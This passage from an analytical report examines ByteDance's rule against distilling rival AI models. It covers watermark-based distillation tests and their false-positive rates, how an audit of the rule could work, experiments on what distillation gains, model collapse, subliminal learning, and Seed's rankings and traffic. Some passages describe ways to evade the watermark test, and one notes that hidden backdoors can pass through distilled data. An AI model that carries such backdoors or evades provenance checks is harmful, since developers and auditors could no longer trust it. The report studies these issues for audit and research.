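If the student never learned from the teacher's watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, it ranks first by chance once in a thousand tests. At this false-positive rate, the method detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three, compared with 29% and 1.3% for the best earlier method.

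With the three-token watermark, the test did no better than chance when at most a tenth of the training examples carried the mark. Student models that had learned math from the teacher showed almost no signal when the auditor asked them about code or had ordinary conversations with them. Further training on clean written examples hid much of the signal, though reinforcement learning did not. A developer who suspects a watermark can also evade the test by having its own model rewrite the teacher's answers before training on them.

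Anthropic began watermarking in August 2026, just after Zhang's speech, so the watermark can't show whether Seed used Claude's answers before then. It could in principle help to check ByteDance's promise after that. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 watermarked models, although several of the older ones may lose the mark if a customer changes the temperature. The mark is also sparse in code, where few words are interchangeable, and coding is among the skills that distillers want most. Only Anthropic can generate the keyed text for the test, so a positive result would come from a company with its own interest in the dispute. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks words and can leave out any watermark, so this test would hardly help with the part of Zhang's rule that covers Kimi K3.

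### How false positives add up

Even an accurate test can accuse more innocent developers than guilty ones if few developers have distilled the teacher in question. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested models that learned from it, $d$ the chance of catching one of these and $f$ the chance of flagging any other model. The share of accusations that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

SCOUT correctly identified 33 of 38 students (87%) and produced no false positives in 38 trials. With so few trials, the true false-positive rate could still be about 8%. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models, five of which learned from Claude. At an 87% detection rate and an 8% false-positive rate, the test would flag about four of the five and nearly eight of the other 95, so only 36% of the flagged models would have learned from Claude. With the watermark test's 45% detection rate and 0.1% false-positive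 rate, that share would rise to about 96%, but the test would miss more than half of the models that learned from Claude.

### What it would take to verify the promise

ByteDance needs to show that it did not distill rival models, and these tests are worse at showing that than at supporting an accusation. Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher model doesn't establish that nobody used one, and that their findings need independent evidence of where the training data came from. Most of that evidence is inside ByteDance.

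An auditor would need a record of every source of training text, including bought data, with the author or supplier, date and conditions of use for each. Random sampling, as in ByteDance's 2023 check, could find some text written by a rival's model, but honestly collected web pages contain such text too. The auditor could tell only from the records whether a passage came from a public forum or from a folder of Claude's answers.

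ByteDance could leave such a folder out of the records. To detect this, the auditor could check whether the amount of text on record accounts for all the computing power that the training run used. A missing 58 billion tokens would be only 0.3% of a 20-trillion-token pre-training run, too little to notice, but nearly 12% of a 500-billion-token post-training run. The auditor should therefore concentrate on post-training.

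Records of outgoing API requests would show whether staff had queried closed models on a large scale. These records would have to cover ByteDance's foreign offices and any resellers, and American suppliers could compare them with their own traffic logs. For open-weight models, an auditor would need records of jobs run on ByteDance's machines. With access to earlier versions of Seed's models, the auditor could also run the before-and-after test that outsiders can't run on Doubao.

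ByteDance reportedly uses some of this information already, in its checks on API use and its stricter filtering of data from open models. This gives its reviewers an advantage over any outside researcher. But they work for the company whose promise is in question, and their checks are meant to stop its researchers from disobeying management, so they would be of little use if management quietly decided to allow distillation.

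An outside auditor could measure how well the checks work by mixing a few hundred passages by Claude and Kimi K3 into a training set, along with passages by people, and counting how many of each the filter removed. ByteDance has published no such error rates for its 2026 checks.

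## Experiments on what distillation gains and what it costs

Published experiments can test some of the technical claims Zhang and Zhu made in defense of the refusal to distill. The results support Zhang's view that a lab will struggle to surpass a model it only imitates. But they also show that distillation can give a student model abilities that thousands of steps of reinforcement learning didn't, so ByteDance is turning down something valuable. Chinese commentators also claim that distillation damages the student. The evidence for this is much weaker, and some of it applies more to self-distillation than to distilling a rival's model.

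### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the clearest test of the gains. DeepSeek trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The first went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The second trained on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning.

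| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored higher than the other copy on every test. It closed 78% of the gap between the other copy and R1 on AIME, and 43% on GPQA. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of time and computation. During training, R1-Zero, an earlier model that learned to reason without worked examples, generated 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps.

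The comparison leaves out what DeepSeek spent on R1, but a lab that distills a rival's model doesn't bear that expense either. A more important limitation is the size of the student. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, and it saw substantial gains only with larger ones. On its own 671-billion-parameter base model, reinforcement learning alone raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, almost as high as R1's. A lab with a strong base model can therefore reach most of R1's performance without a teacher, at least in mathematics. DeepSeek concluded, much as Zhang told Seed's staff, that distillation is economical and effective but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

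DeepSeek's figures also allow a rough check of Zhu's complaint that distilled data hides the quality of pre-training. DeepSeek trained six base models on R1's examples. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 69.7% on AIME and the 32-billion-parameter one scored 72.6%, a difference of less than one problem in a test of 30. It would be hard to tell from those scores alone which base model was better. But the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%, so distillation doesn't hide large differences. It may hide the small ones that a lab has to detect when it compares two versions of its pre-training.

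### When a teacher saves computing power

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined distillation during pre-training. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities, and the researchers measured how well the students predicted ordinary text.

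The result depends on who pays for the teacher. If $N$ is a model's number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens it trains on, and $S$ and $T$ stand for student and teacher, the total number of calculations is roughly

$$C \approx 6N_SD_S + 2N_TD_S + 6N_TD_T$$

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher over the student's text to get its probabilities, and the third is for training the teacher. For a student with 3 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 30 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.8, 6 and 10.8 times $10^{22}$ floating-point operations. Distillation takes about ten times as much compute as training the student alone if the lab has to build the teacher, and a little over four times as much if the teacher already exists. If the lab has also saved the teacher's probabilities,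 distillation takes no extra compute.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation saves computing power only if the teacher model already exists or will have other uses. A lab that has no teacher and wants only one good model should train it directly. Even with a teacher, distillation saves computing power only up to a certain amount of training, which is greater for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well.

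Seed would have been in the favorable position because its rivals had already built the teachers. ByteDance can afford to get closer to the point where ordinary training catches up with distillation, but the model it is interested in, with more than 5 trillion parameters, would move that point further away. The comparison is limited because such a model would be hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments. Seed's researchers also wanted to add text from rivals' models to their pre-training rather than pre-train on a teacher's probabilities, which suppliers of closed models don't usually provide in full.

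The experiments also confirmed the "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse. Better teachers are harder for the student to imitate. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes something similar in reasoning models. Developers of the leading fully open projects have had trouble switching to the strongest teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works better as a teacher. Claude may therefore not be the best teacher for every student, even if it is the best model.

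### How much data reasoning and tool use require

A student model can learn some reasoning from very little data. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, by Hu, Lu and colleagues, reports a notable improvement from fewer than 920 examples. Larger programs usually use far more for this stage, about a million prompts by Lambert's estimate, and DeepSeek used 800,000. DeepSeek's figure is less than 3% of the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. Not every exchange makes a usable example, but by this measure the alleged campaigns were easily large enough to matter.

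Long reasoning traces make training expensive, so researchers have tried shortening them. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) had two large open-weight models write about 283,000 correct traces each. Other models then shortened the traces to 8.6–21% of their original length, which reduced training tokens to 12–30% of the original number. Anthropic shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but if student models learn well from shortened traces, those summaries may reveal more than Anthropic intends.

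For tool use, the teacher's decisions matter more than the documents it reads. *AgentTune* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter teacher that answered legal questions by splitting them up, searching for one fact, refining the search and combining the results. Its students trained on complete records of this work, but the training ignored errors in predicting the retrieved passages, which the teacher hadn't written. On a test of legal documents, a half-billion-parameter student scored 45.8, compared with 41.0 when it was also trained to predict the passages. These models are tiny and the task is narrow, so the result is weak evidence of how much Claude's records would improve a model like Seed's.

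*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) notes that training on a teacher's records is a common first step before reinforcement learning on tool use. This agrees with the researchers who told 36Kr that distillation serves as a cold start.

A small model can also use a teacher's know-how without training on it. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), a teacher writes notes on planning, subtasks and individual functions, and the small model receives them as it works. In one case, a model with 4 billion parameters had to pay people named in a trip note. Without the teacher's notes, it didn't look up the names in the contact list, called a function that didn't exist, and reread the same documentation until it ran out of steps. With them, it completed the payments. Zhang's rule, as reported, covers training, so it isn't clear whether it allows Seed's engineers to give their model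 instructions that Claude wrote.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In 2023, projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna encouraged the belief that small developers could catch up with OpenAI by training on its models' answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

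On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers that were often wrong. In one example, the imitation explained a machine learning method in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the explanation was completely inaccurate.

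Scores rose steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised open-source developers to build better base models rather than take the "shortcut" of imitation. That is close to ByteDance's position, but the finding counts against Zhu's complaint about feedback, because the base model's quality was still easy to see after imitation training.

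Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When the researchers trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in a factual test, its accuracy on that test quickly approached ChatGPT's. Seed's researchers had also wanted to improve specific skills, such as coding and tool use, so this part of the study supports their case.

Models distilled from R1 later showed that a student can learn more than style. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9% on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16%. The students' training examples contained long reasoning, and their base models were newer and stronger than those of 2023. But the smallest student's ability was narrow, and it scored 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%. None of the six students matched R1 on any of the four tests in the table above.

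A student model can outperform its teacher. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average try, but it solved 90% at least once in 64 tries. A developer who keeps only the correct answers can therefore build a training set that is better than the teacher's usual work. Busbridge and colleagues also observed students that predicted text better than their teachers. But their formula for the student's error assumes that a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

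A student that merges several specialist teachers can also match or beat them, as Xiaomi's did in most areas. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that these teachers are usually no larger than the student. Xiaomi's result doesn't contradict Zhang, because the specialists had first improved through reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek didn't use reinforcement learning on its distilled students, although it expected that doing so could improve them substantially. Its results don't show what would have happened if Seed had started with a rival's answers and then trained further by its own methods. Lambert thinks most of the work would have remained. A lab entering a new field, such as advanced physics, can use a stronger model's answers to get started, but it then needs a long process of filtering, generating more data and reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation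 contributes less to the finished model as labs do more reinforcement learning. If he is right, Seed gave up less by refusing in 2026 than it would have in early 2025, but his view is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result.

### Model collapse

In an article for Leiphone, Gao criticizes distillation more harshly than Zhang or Zhu did. Gao argues that it has an irreversible flaw, "model collapse", and compares it to inbreeding, where the first generation looks healthy but diversity is disappearing and defects emerge later. Gao cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* and a study by researchers at Meta, but neither supports the claim very well because they tested something different from what Seed's researchers had proposed.

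The *Nature* paper is Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues' *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). In the main language experiment, according to DailyAI's *AI models face collapse when trained on AI-generated data, study finds* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned a small model, OPT-125m, on a text collection called WikiText-2 and had it generate new text. They trained the next generation of the model on that text and repeated the process. Small errors accumulated until the output became gibberish, according to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs*. In the abstract, the researchers warn that the original material's rare content, its "tails", disappears.

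A simplified example shows why repetition matters. Suppose a rare expression should appear three times, on average, in the text that the first model generates. Each later model learns exactly how often the expression appeared in the previous model's text. The chance that it has disappeared by round $n$ is about

$$e^{-3(1-q_{n-1})}, \qquad q_0=0,\quad q_k=e^{\,q_{k-1}-1}$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that a single appearance leaves no trace after $k$ more rounds. The expression has a 5% chance of being gone after one round, 39% after five and 60% after ten. Once it is gone, no later model can learn it.

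A lab that distills a stronger rival does so once, so its student may miss some of what the teacher knows, but the loss doesn't build up over generations. Seed's researchers also wanted to keep their own pre-training, so the student would still have learned rare expressions from human-written text. The procedure that broke the small model is more like self-distillation, which ByteDance allows, especially if Seed trains each new model on text generated by the previous one.

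Even then, collapse can be avoided. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that it no longer occurs when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. In the example, the original appearances of the rare expression would stay in every later training set. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows mathematically that, for a standard method of fitting models, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share shrinks towards nothing, but only under certain assumptions. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and lists regularly adding new real data as one remedy.

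Gao's other source is Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who studied mixtures of real and synthetic data. Gao reports that one part synthetic data in a thousand is enough to cause collapse, a figure that *Context Collapse* (2026) also gives, while the October 2024 version of the paper gives 1% as its example. Either figure sounds alarming. But "collapse" here means that adding more data eventually stops reducing the error. In the simplest case that Dohmatob and colleagues analyze, a linear model with a great deal of data, the error can't fall below roughly

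$$\zeta \simeq p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. Because the share is squared, the floor at 0.1% synthetic data is a millionth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. At 1% it is a ten-thousandth, and at 50% it is a quarter. A lab would have to remove almost every other source of error before it noticed the floor at 0.1%.

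Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so text written by people can qualify. If a lab wants a model to solve hard programming problems, correct solutions from a stronger model may be closer to its goal than most text on the web. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) disputes the more pessimistic predictions, arguing that error will probably not grow without limit if data accumulates, even if human data becomes a vanishing share of the internet.

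This research is more relevant to Zhu's own plan. If half of a model's pre-training tokens are synthetic, the floor in the formula is no longer negligible, and its height depends on the quality of the synthetic data. It is therefore sensible for Zhu to insist on discarding most of what Seed's models generate, and the same filtering would be sensible if another company's models generated the data.

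### Traits a student inherits

Gao also warns that a distilled model adopts its teacher's vocabulary and preferences. The warning about vocabulary doesn't apply when a student trains on its teacher's text, because the student can split the text into its own tokens. Gao is partly right about preferences. A student can learn a visible preference by imitating it, as it learns a writing style. It can sometimes also acquire a preference from data that seems unrelated to that preference, which researchers call subliminal learning.

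Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the procedure, which follows a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a student on the remaining sequences, without telling it about cats.
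4. They ask the student for its favorite animal. It says "cat" more often than it did before.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the 2025 study found this transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model. One explanation is that two copies of a model use the same internal numbers for the same things. A preference for cats would slightly change which digits the teacher picks, and the easiest way for a student with the same base model to imitate those digits would be to acquire the preference too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, with each as the other's teacher, and found no transfer. For example, after training on numbers from an OLMo model that preferred cats, Qwen chose cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2% before.

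Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters $W_0$ alone and learns a small addition:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the addition can be. In one test, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32. At the same rank, the share was only 12.9% without the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

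Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found subliminal learning in a model with 160 million parameters even when they trained all its parameters. They also found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did, and the median increase among those students.

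| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

All rows but the last come from Pythia, a family of small research models. The last row pairs Pythia with OLMo. If larger models behave similarly, Seed would pick up little from Claude or Kimi K3 in this way, because its models don't share a base with either. Self-distillation carries more risk because the teacher and student often share a base. Tang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek and others use to merge their own specialist models, passed on preferences more consistently and with less training than number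 sequences did.

They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after researchers had filtered it. A preference can show up in many more ways in text than in a list of numbers, and Seed's researchers wanted to use rivals' text. A liking for wolves would be harmless in a chatbot, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A lab that distills a rival's model can't inspect how the rival trained it.

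### ByteDance's own test case

The two base models of Seed-OSS-36B, one pre-trained with synthetic data and one without, could help answer some of these questions. 勇哥AI笔记 (2025), in *字节开源Seed-OSS模型,36B的理想尺寸,但中文好像不行*, puts the pre-training data at 12 trillion tokens. The article argues that developers add synthetic and instruction data during pre-training mainly to raise the base model's scores and look good on leaderboards, and praises ByteDance for being open about the practice.

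A higher score for the version with synthetic data wouldn't by itself prove it was the more capable base model. Instruction data contains many questions with answers, so a model may score better because it has learned the format of a test. The version without that data might catch up after a little post-training. If ByteDance's own models wrote the synthetic data, the difference also wouldn't measure what a rival's outputs could add.

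The pair is more useful for testing Zhu's claim about feedback. A researcher could measure the gap between the two base models before and after giving both the same post-training on answers from a stronger open-weight model. If a five-point gap shrank to one, as in the earlier example, Zhu's worry would look justified, but if it shrank only to four, distillation would have hidden very little. The researcher would also need to repeat the test with the same amount of post-training data from people, because any good post-training might narrow the gap. Seed could run the same test on its newer models while keeping the distilled versions separate from Doubao.

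## Rankings and usage figures for ByteDance's models

Zhang told Seed's staff in July that he could accept models that lagged the industry for a while. ByteDance's best language model at the time, Seed 2.1 Pro, was a month old. According to Gao, it ranked 21st on the list by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 Max seventh and DeepSeek V4 Flash eighth. On Code Arena WebDev, which ranks models by how well they build websites, Seed 2.1 Pro was 16th, K3 second and GLM-5.2 sixth.

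### What the rankings measure

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the scores. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, now consists of nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company introduced this version on 27 October, so rankings from the summer are based on an older set of tests.

Arena, which runs Code Arena WebDev, relies on votes instead. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains that a user asks for a website, sees what two anonymous models have built and picks the better one. A method called the Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. On Arena's usual scale, the chance that a user prefers model A to model B is

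$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. According to Arena (2026), the WebDev ranking had collected 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June. Claude Fable 5 then had 1,654 points and GLM-5.2 had 1,593, so users would have preferred Claude's website about 59% of the time.

Arena also ranks models on ordinary conversation, and Seed did much better there earlier in the year. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) put the model sixth for text and third for images on 16 February. CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that it was the best Chinese model on Arena a month later. (Dola is Doubao's name abroad.) The model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 39 points, which the report converted to 2.7%. The percentage means little, because the zero on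 Arena's scale is arbitrary. By Arena's rating formula, users would have chosen Claude in about 56% of votes between the two.

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | ByteDance's model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Arena, text | Seed 2.0: 6th | |
| March | Arena | Seed 2.0: best Chinese model | Claude Opus 4.6 led by 39 points |
| Around the July meeting | Artificial Analysis | Seed 2.1 Pro: 21st | Kimi K3 2nd, Qwen 3.8 Max 4th |
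| Around the July meeting | Code Arena WebDev | Seed 2.1 Pro: 16th | Kimi K3 2nd, GLM-5.2 6th |

The fall from March to July was less steep than it looks in the table. The later rankings put more weight on programming and long tasks, where Seed was weaker, and less on the friendly, well-organized answers to easy questions that people chatting with a model may like. Rivals also released stronger models between March and July.

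The rank of 21st may also exaggerate the gap, because Artificial Analysis lists a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. In its *Comparison of Models*, dated 17 November, three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 filled the top three places. If the summer list worked the same way, fewer than 20 distinct models ranked ahead of Seed 2.1 Pro.

ByteDance's own figures gave a much better impression of the model. 张 reported in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线* at its launch in June that it roughly equaled Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, and came close to GPT-5.5 on a test of long software projects. ByteDance also announced the highest score on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations. These results may all be accurate, but a company chooses which results to announce, and Zhang Chi had described a lab where each team leader was responsible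 for doing well on particular tests. ByteDance also compared Seed 2.1 Pro with models that Fable 5 and K3 soon surpassed.

### The gap since August

Seed has yet to release the next generation of its language model. According to 邓 and 张's summary, Zhu described it on 3 December as a plan. LM Market Cap's *ByteDance Models* (2026), a catalog checked on 7 November, lists nothing newer than Seed 2.1. The catalog is weak evidence because it omits even Seed 2.1 Pro.

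All four Chinese developers in the summer's top ten have since updated their models. On 3 November Artificial Analysis compared 15 selected models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a newer version of Qwen3.8 Max. Kimi K3.1 Pro placed between sixth and eighth in each of six professional fields, such as law, medicine and engineering. None of the 15 came from ByteDance. Because Artificial Analysis chose which models to include, that doesn't mean ByteDance's would have ranked below them all, but it does suggest that ByteDance was no longer among the developers people most wanted to compare.

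In June ByteDance launched Doubao-Seed-Evolving, which 张 says the company updates two to four times a month without customers having to switch models. At that rate, it would have had about 11 to 22 updates by early December. These small improvements might have kept Seed level with some competitors, but they are unlikely to have matched a full new release from each of four rivals. Seed's gap with the leading Chinese labs has therefore probably grown since July.

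钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) quotes Liang as saying in August that the gap with the foreign leaders had widened "somewhat". In a December speech meant to attract young researchers, Zhu said ByteDance was still clearly behind labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He didn't say whether the gap had changed, though the speech would have been a good occasion to mention it if it had narrowed.

A proper measurement needs scores on a fixed scale, such as the Progress Index that Artificial Analysis now publishes. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model that passed many easy tests in 2025 can be compared with one that passed a few hard tests in 2026. Comparing the current Seed model with K3.1 Pro on that index would be more informative than comparing their ranks, because a model's rank also falls when another developer releases a better one.

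### Doubao's users and traffic

ByteDance's Doubao app remains popular with ordinary users. The Chinese outlet DoNews reported in December 2025 that Doubao had passed 100 million daily users, and by August 2026 it had more than twice as many. 钛媒体's higher figure of 345 million counts monthly rather than daily users.

陈 and 高 reported that Doubao's models used 120 trillion tokens in March and 180 trillion in June, when ByteDance had planned for 250 to 300 trillion. These figures are daily averages, though they look like monthly totals, as 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) makes clear in its report on a June speech by Tan Dai.

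Tan said that use had grown more than tenfold in a year and showed no sign of slowing, but growth appears to have slowed. Tenfold growth in a year averages about 21% a month, while the rise from 120 to 180 trillion in three months averages only 14%. ByteDance would have needed growth of 28% a month to reach the bottom of its target range and 36% to reach the top.

This shortfall is poor evidence that the refusal to distill has hurt ByteDance. People close to Volcano Engine told 陈 and 高 that more than half of the tokens came from the video generator Seedance and the image generator Seedream. They attributed the slowdown to video too, saying that the market for short online dramas had stopped growing and the economy had changed. A better language model might have made up the difference, but ByteDance missed its target mainly in video generation, its strongest field.

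By the same breakdown, language accounts for fewer than 90 trillion tokens a day. Zhu thought a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens for its synthetic data, which would equal more than 11 days of Seed's language traffic, about twice the number of days calculated from its total traffic.

Most of the traffic also seems to come from ByteDance's own apps. 证券时报 reports that models on China's public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, 49.5% of them on Volcano Engine. That is about 2.6 trillion a day. If Doubao's use grew tenfold between mid-2025 and June 2026, its models were already handling up to 18 trillion tokens a day at the start of that period, so outside customers accounted for perhaps 15% of the total. ByteDance is still China's largest seller of model access, which is a considerable success, but one partly due to price. It charges 6 yuan per million input tokens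 and 30 yuan per million output tokens for Seed 2.1 Pro, and says this is almost 80% cheaper than Anthropic's leading models.

Being behind has hurt ByteDance more visibly in sales to programmers. According to 陈 and 高, better coding models helped bring Zhipu's annual recurring revenue above $1 billion and Moonshot's above $300 million. Volcano Engine took in about 15 billion yuan in 2025 and wants more than 40 billion this year. It is relying heavily on Seedance to get there. 钛媒体 puts Seedance's revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, which is more than Zhipu's and Moonshot's figures combined and just enough to pay for the computing that Doubao uses. 钛媒体 also reports that Doubao itself earned less than a million yuan a day, or about 0.005 yuan per daily user. ByteDance introduced paid subscriptions in May at 68, 200 and 500 yuan, and some users complained online that Doubao was stupid and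 now cost money too.

### How much of the gap the rule explains

ByteDance trails both the leading American labs and several smaller Chinese ones. Restricted access to chips helps explain its gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, but explains much less of its gap with Moonshot and Zhipu. Those two labs face the same American controls, and 陈 and 高 say ByteDance has the most computing power in China.

The refusal to distill is a more plausible explanation for the second gap. Employees called it one reason for the lag, and researchers told 36Kr in August that its effect could grow over time. They said models gain coding and agent skills much more slowly without distillation. A weaker model attracts fewer programmers, so the lab collects less feedback from real work and its next model improves less.

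Suppose that refusing to distill costs a model $g$ points in its first version, and that a deficit in one version causes a further loss of a fraction $r$ of that deficit in the next. After many versions, the total deficit approaches

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

An initial loss of four points would grow to eight if $r$ were one half, but only to five if it were one fifth. Most Chinese labs may well have a high $r$. ByteDance can lower its own by having its engineers use Seed's models, though 陈 and 高 doubt that this is enough. Doubao's 200 million daily users are of limited help because few of them ask it to repair a large program.

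The ranking at the time of the meeting fits the researchers' explanation. All four Chinese models in the top ten came from companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude. But Anthropic also accused three other companies, MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and none of them had a model in the top ten. If distillation was enough to overtake ByteDance so decisively, those companies should have done better.

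Timing is another reason to doubt that the refusal to distill can by itself explain the sudden fall. ByteDance's management had reportedly been turning down distillation since January 2025, but Seed 2.0 was still China's best model on Arena in March 2026. The policy stayed the same, so something else must have changed, most likely the importance of coding. According to 陈 and 高, ByteDance spent the Lunar New Year holiday handling a rush of consumers, while Anthropic won over programmers and businesses with its Opus models. China's large internet companies then realized that they had missed their chance in coding, where Zhipu and Moonshot had started earlier and were clearly ahead.

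The late start and the refusal to distill probably worsened each other's effects. Most of the accused labs wanted Claude's coding and tool-use abilities, and a lab that starts late has the most to gain from a teacher model. Refusing put ByteDance at less of a disadvantage in early 2025, when labs were competing mainly on mathematics and general conversation. Controlled experiments confirm that a teacher model can help a great deal with programming, though they used much smaller models.

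Seed had organizational problems too. ByteDance often has several teams work on the same task and keeps the winner's product. That worked for its video apps, but building a large language model requires people to share chips and data. 陈 and 高 report that executives were trying hard to end the practice at Seed. Seed also lost more than 70 people in about a year, DoNews reported in April, including 30 who took AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. That is only 3% or 4% of the roughly 2,000 researchers 钛媒体 counts at Seed, but those who left included leading researchers, and 钛媒体 lists the former head of the language model team among them.

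Seed 2.1 Pro's size may also limit its performance, with or without distillation. ByteDance hasn't published the model's parameter count, but Zhu's insistence that the next model must be markedly larger suggests that Seed thinks the current one is too small.

Nobody outside ByteDance can tell how much of the gap each cause explains, and ByteDance probably can't either, because it never trained the same model with and without a rival's data. The employees seem about right to call the refusal "one reason" for the gap. It probably hurt Seed a good deal in coding and tool use, and rather little in the kinds of work where Seed was still competitive in the spring.

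### Seedance as a counterexample

Seedance suggests that ByteDance can lead a field without copying anyone. 陈 and 高 mention no outside teacher model in their account of how ByteDance built Seedance 2.0. They write that Kuaishou's Kling team also tried training larger video models but stopped partway. ByteDance continued, showing the sort of patience Zhang had asked for.

Seedance 2.0's lead was smaller than the praise suggests. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* compares preliminary scores from Arena, where Seedance 2.0 had 1,460 points for making videos from text and 1,454 for making them from images. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 had 1,444 in both. By the formula above, viewers would have preferred Seedance in about 52% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis, which also asks people to choose between videos, put HappyHorse first in three of its four categories.

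A teacher model was also less necessary for video than for language, most obviously because the Seedance team was already in the lead and had no better model to learn from. Seed's language team was behind Claude and K3, so it gave up much more by refusing to distill.

ByteDance also has more training material for video than for coding. Gao writes that people post more than 80 million short videos a day on Douyin, far more than ByteDance could get by paying for a rival's clips. The company has no comparable stock of expert programmers' work with the reasoning written out. A viewer can judge a ten-second clip at a glance, but a coding model may work for hours before anyone learns that an early decision was wrong. Good examples of each step are therefore valuable for training coding models, and distillation supplies them.

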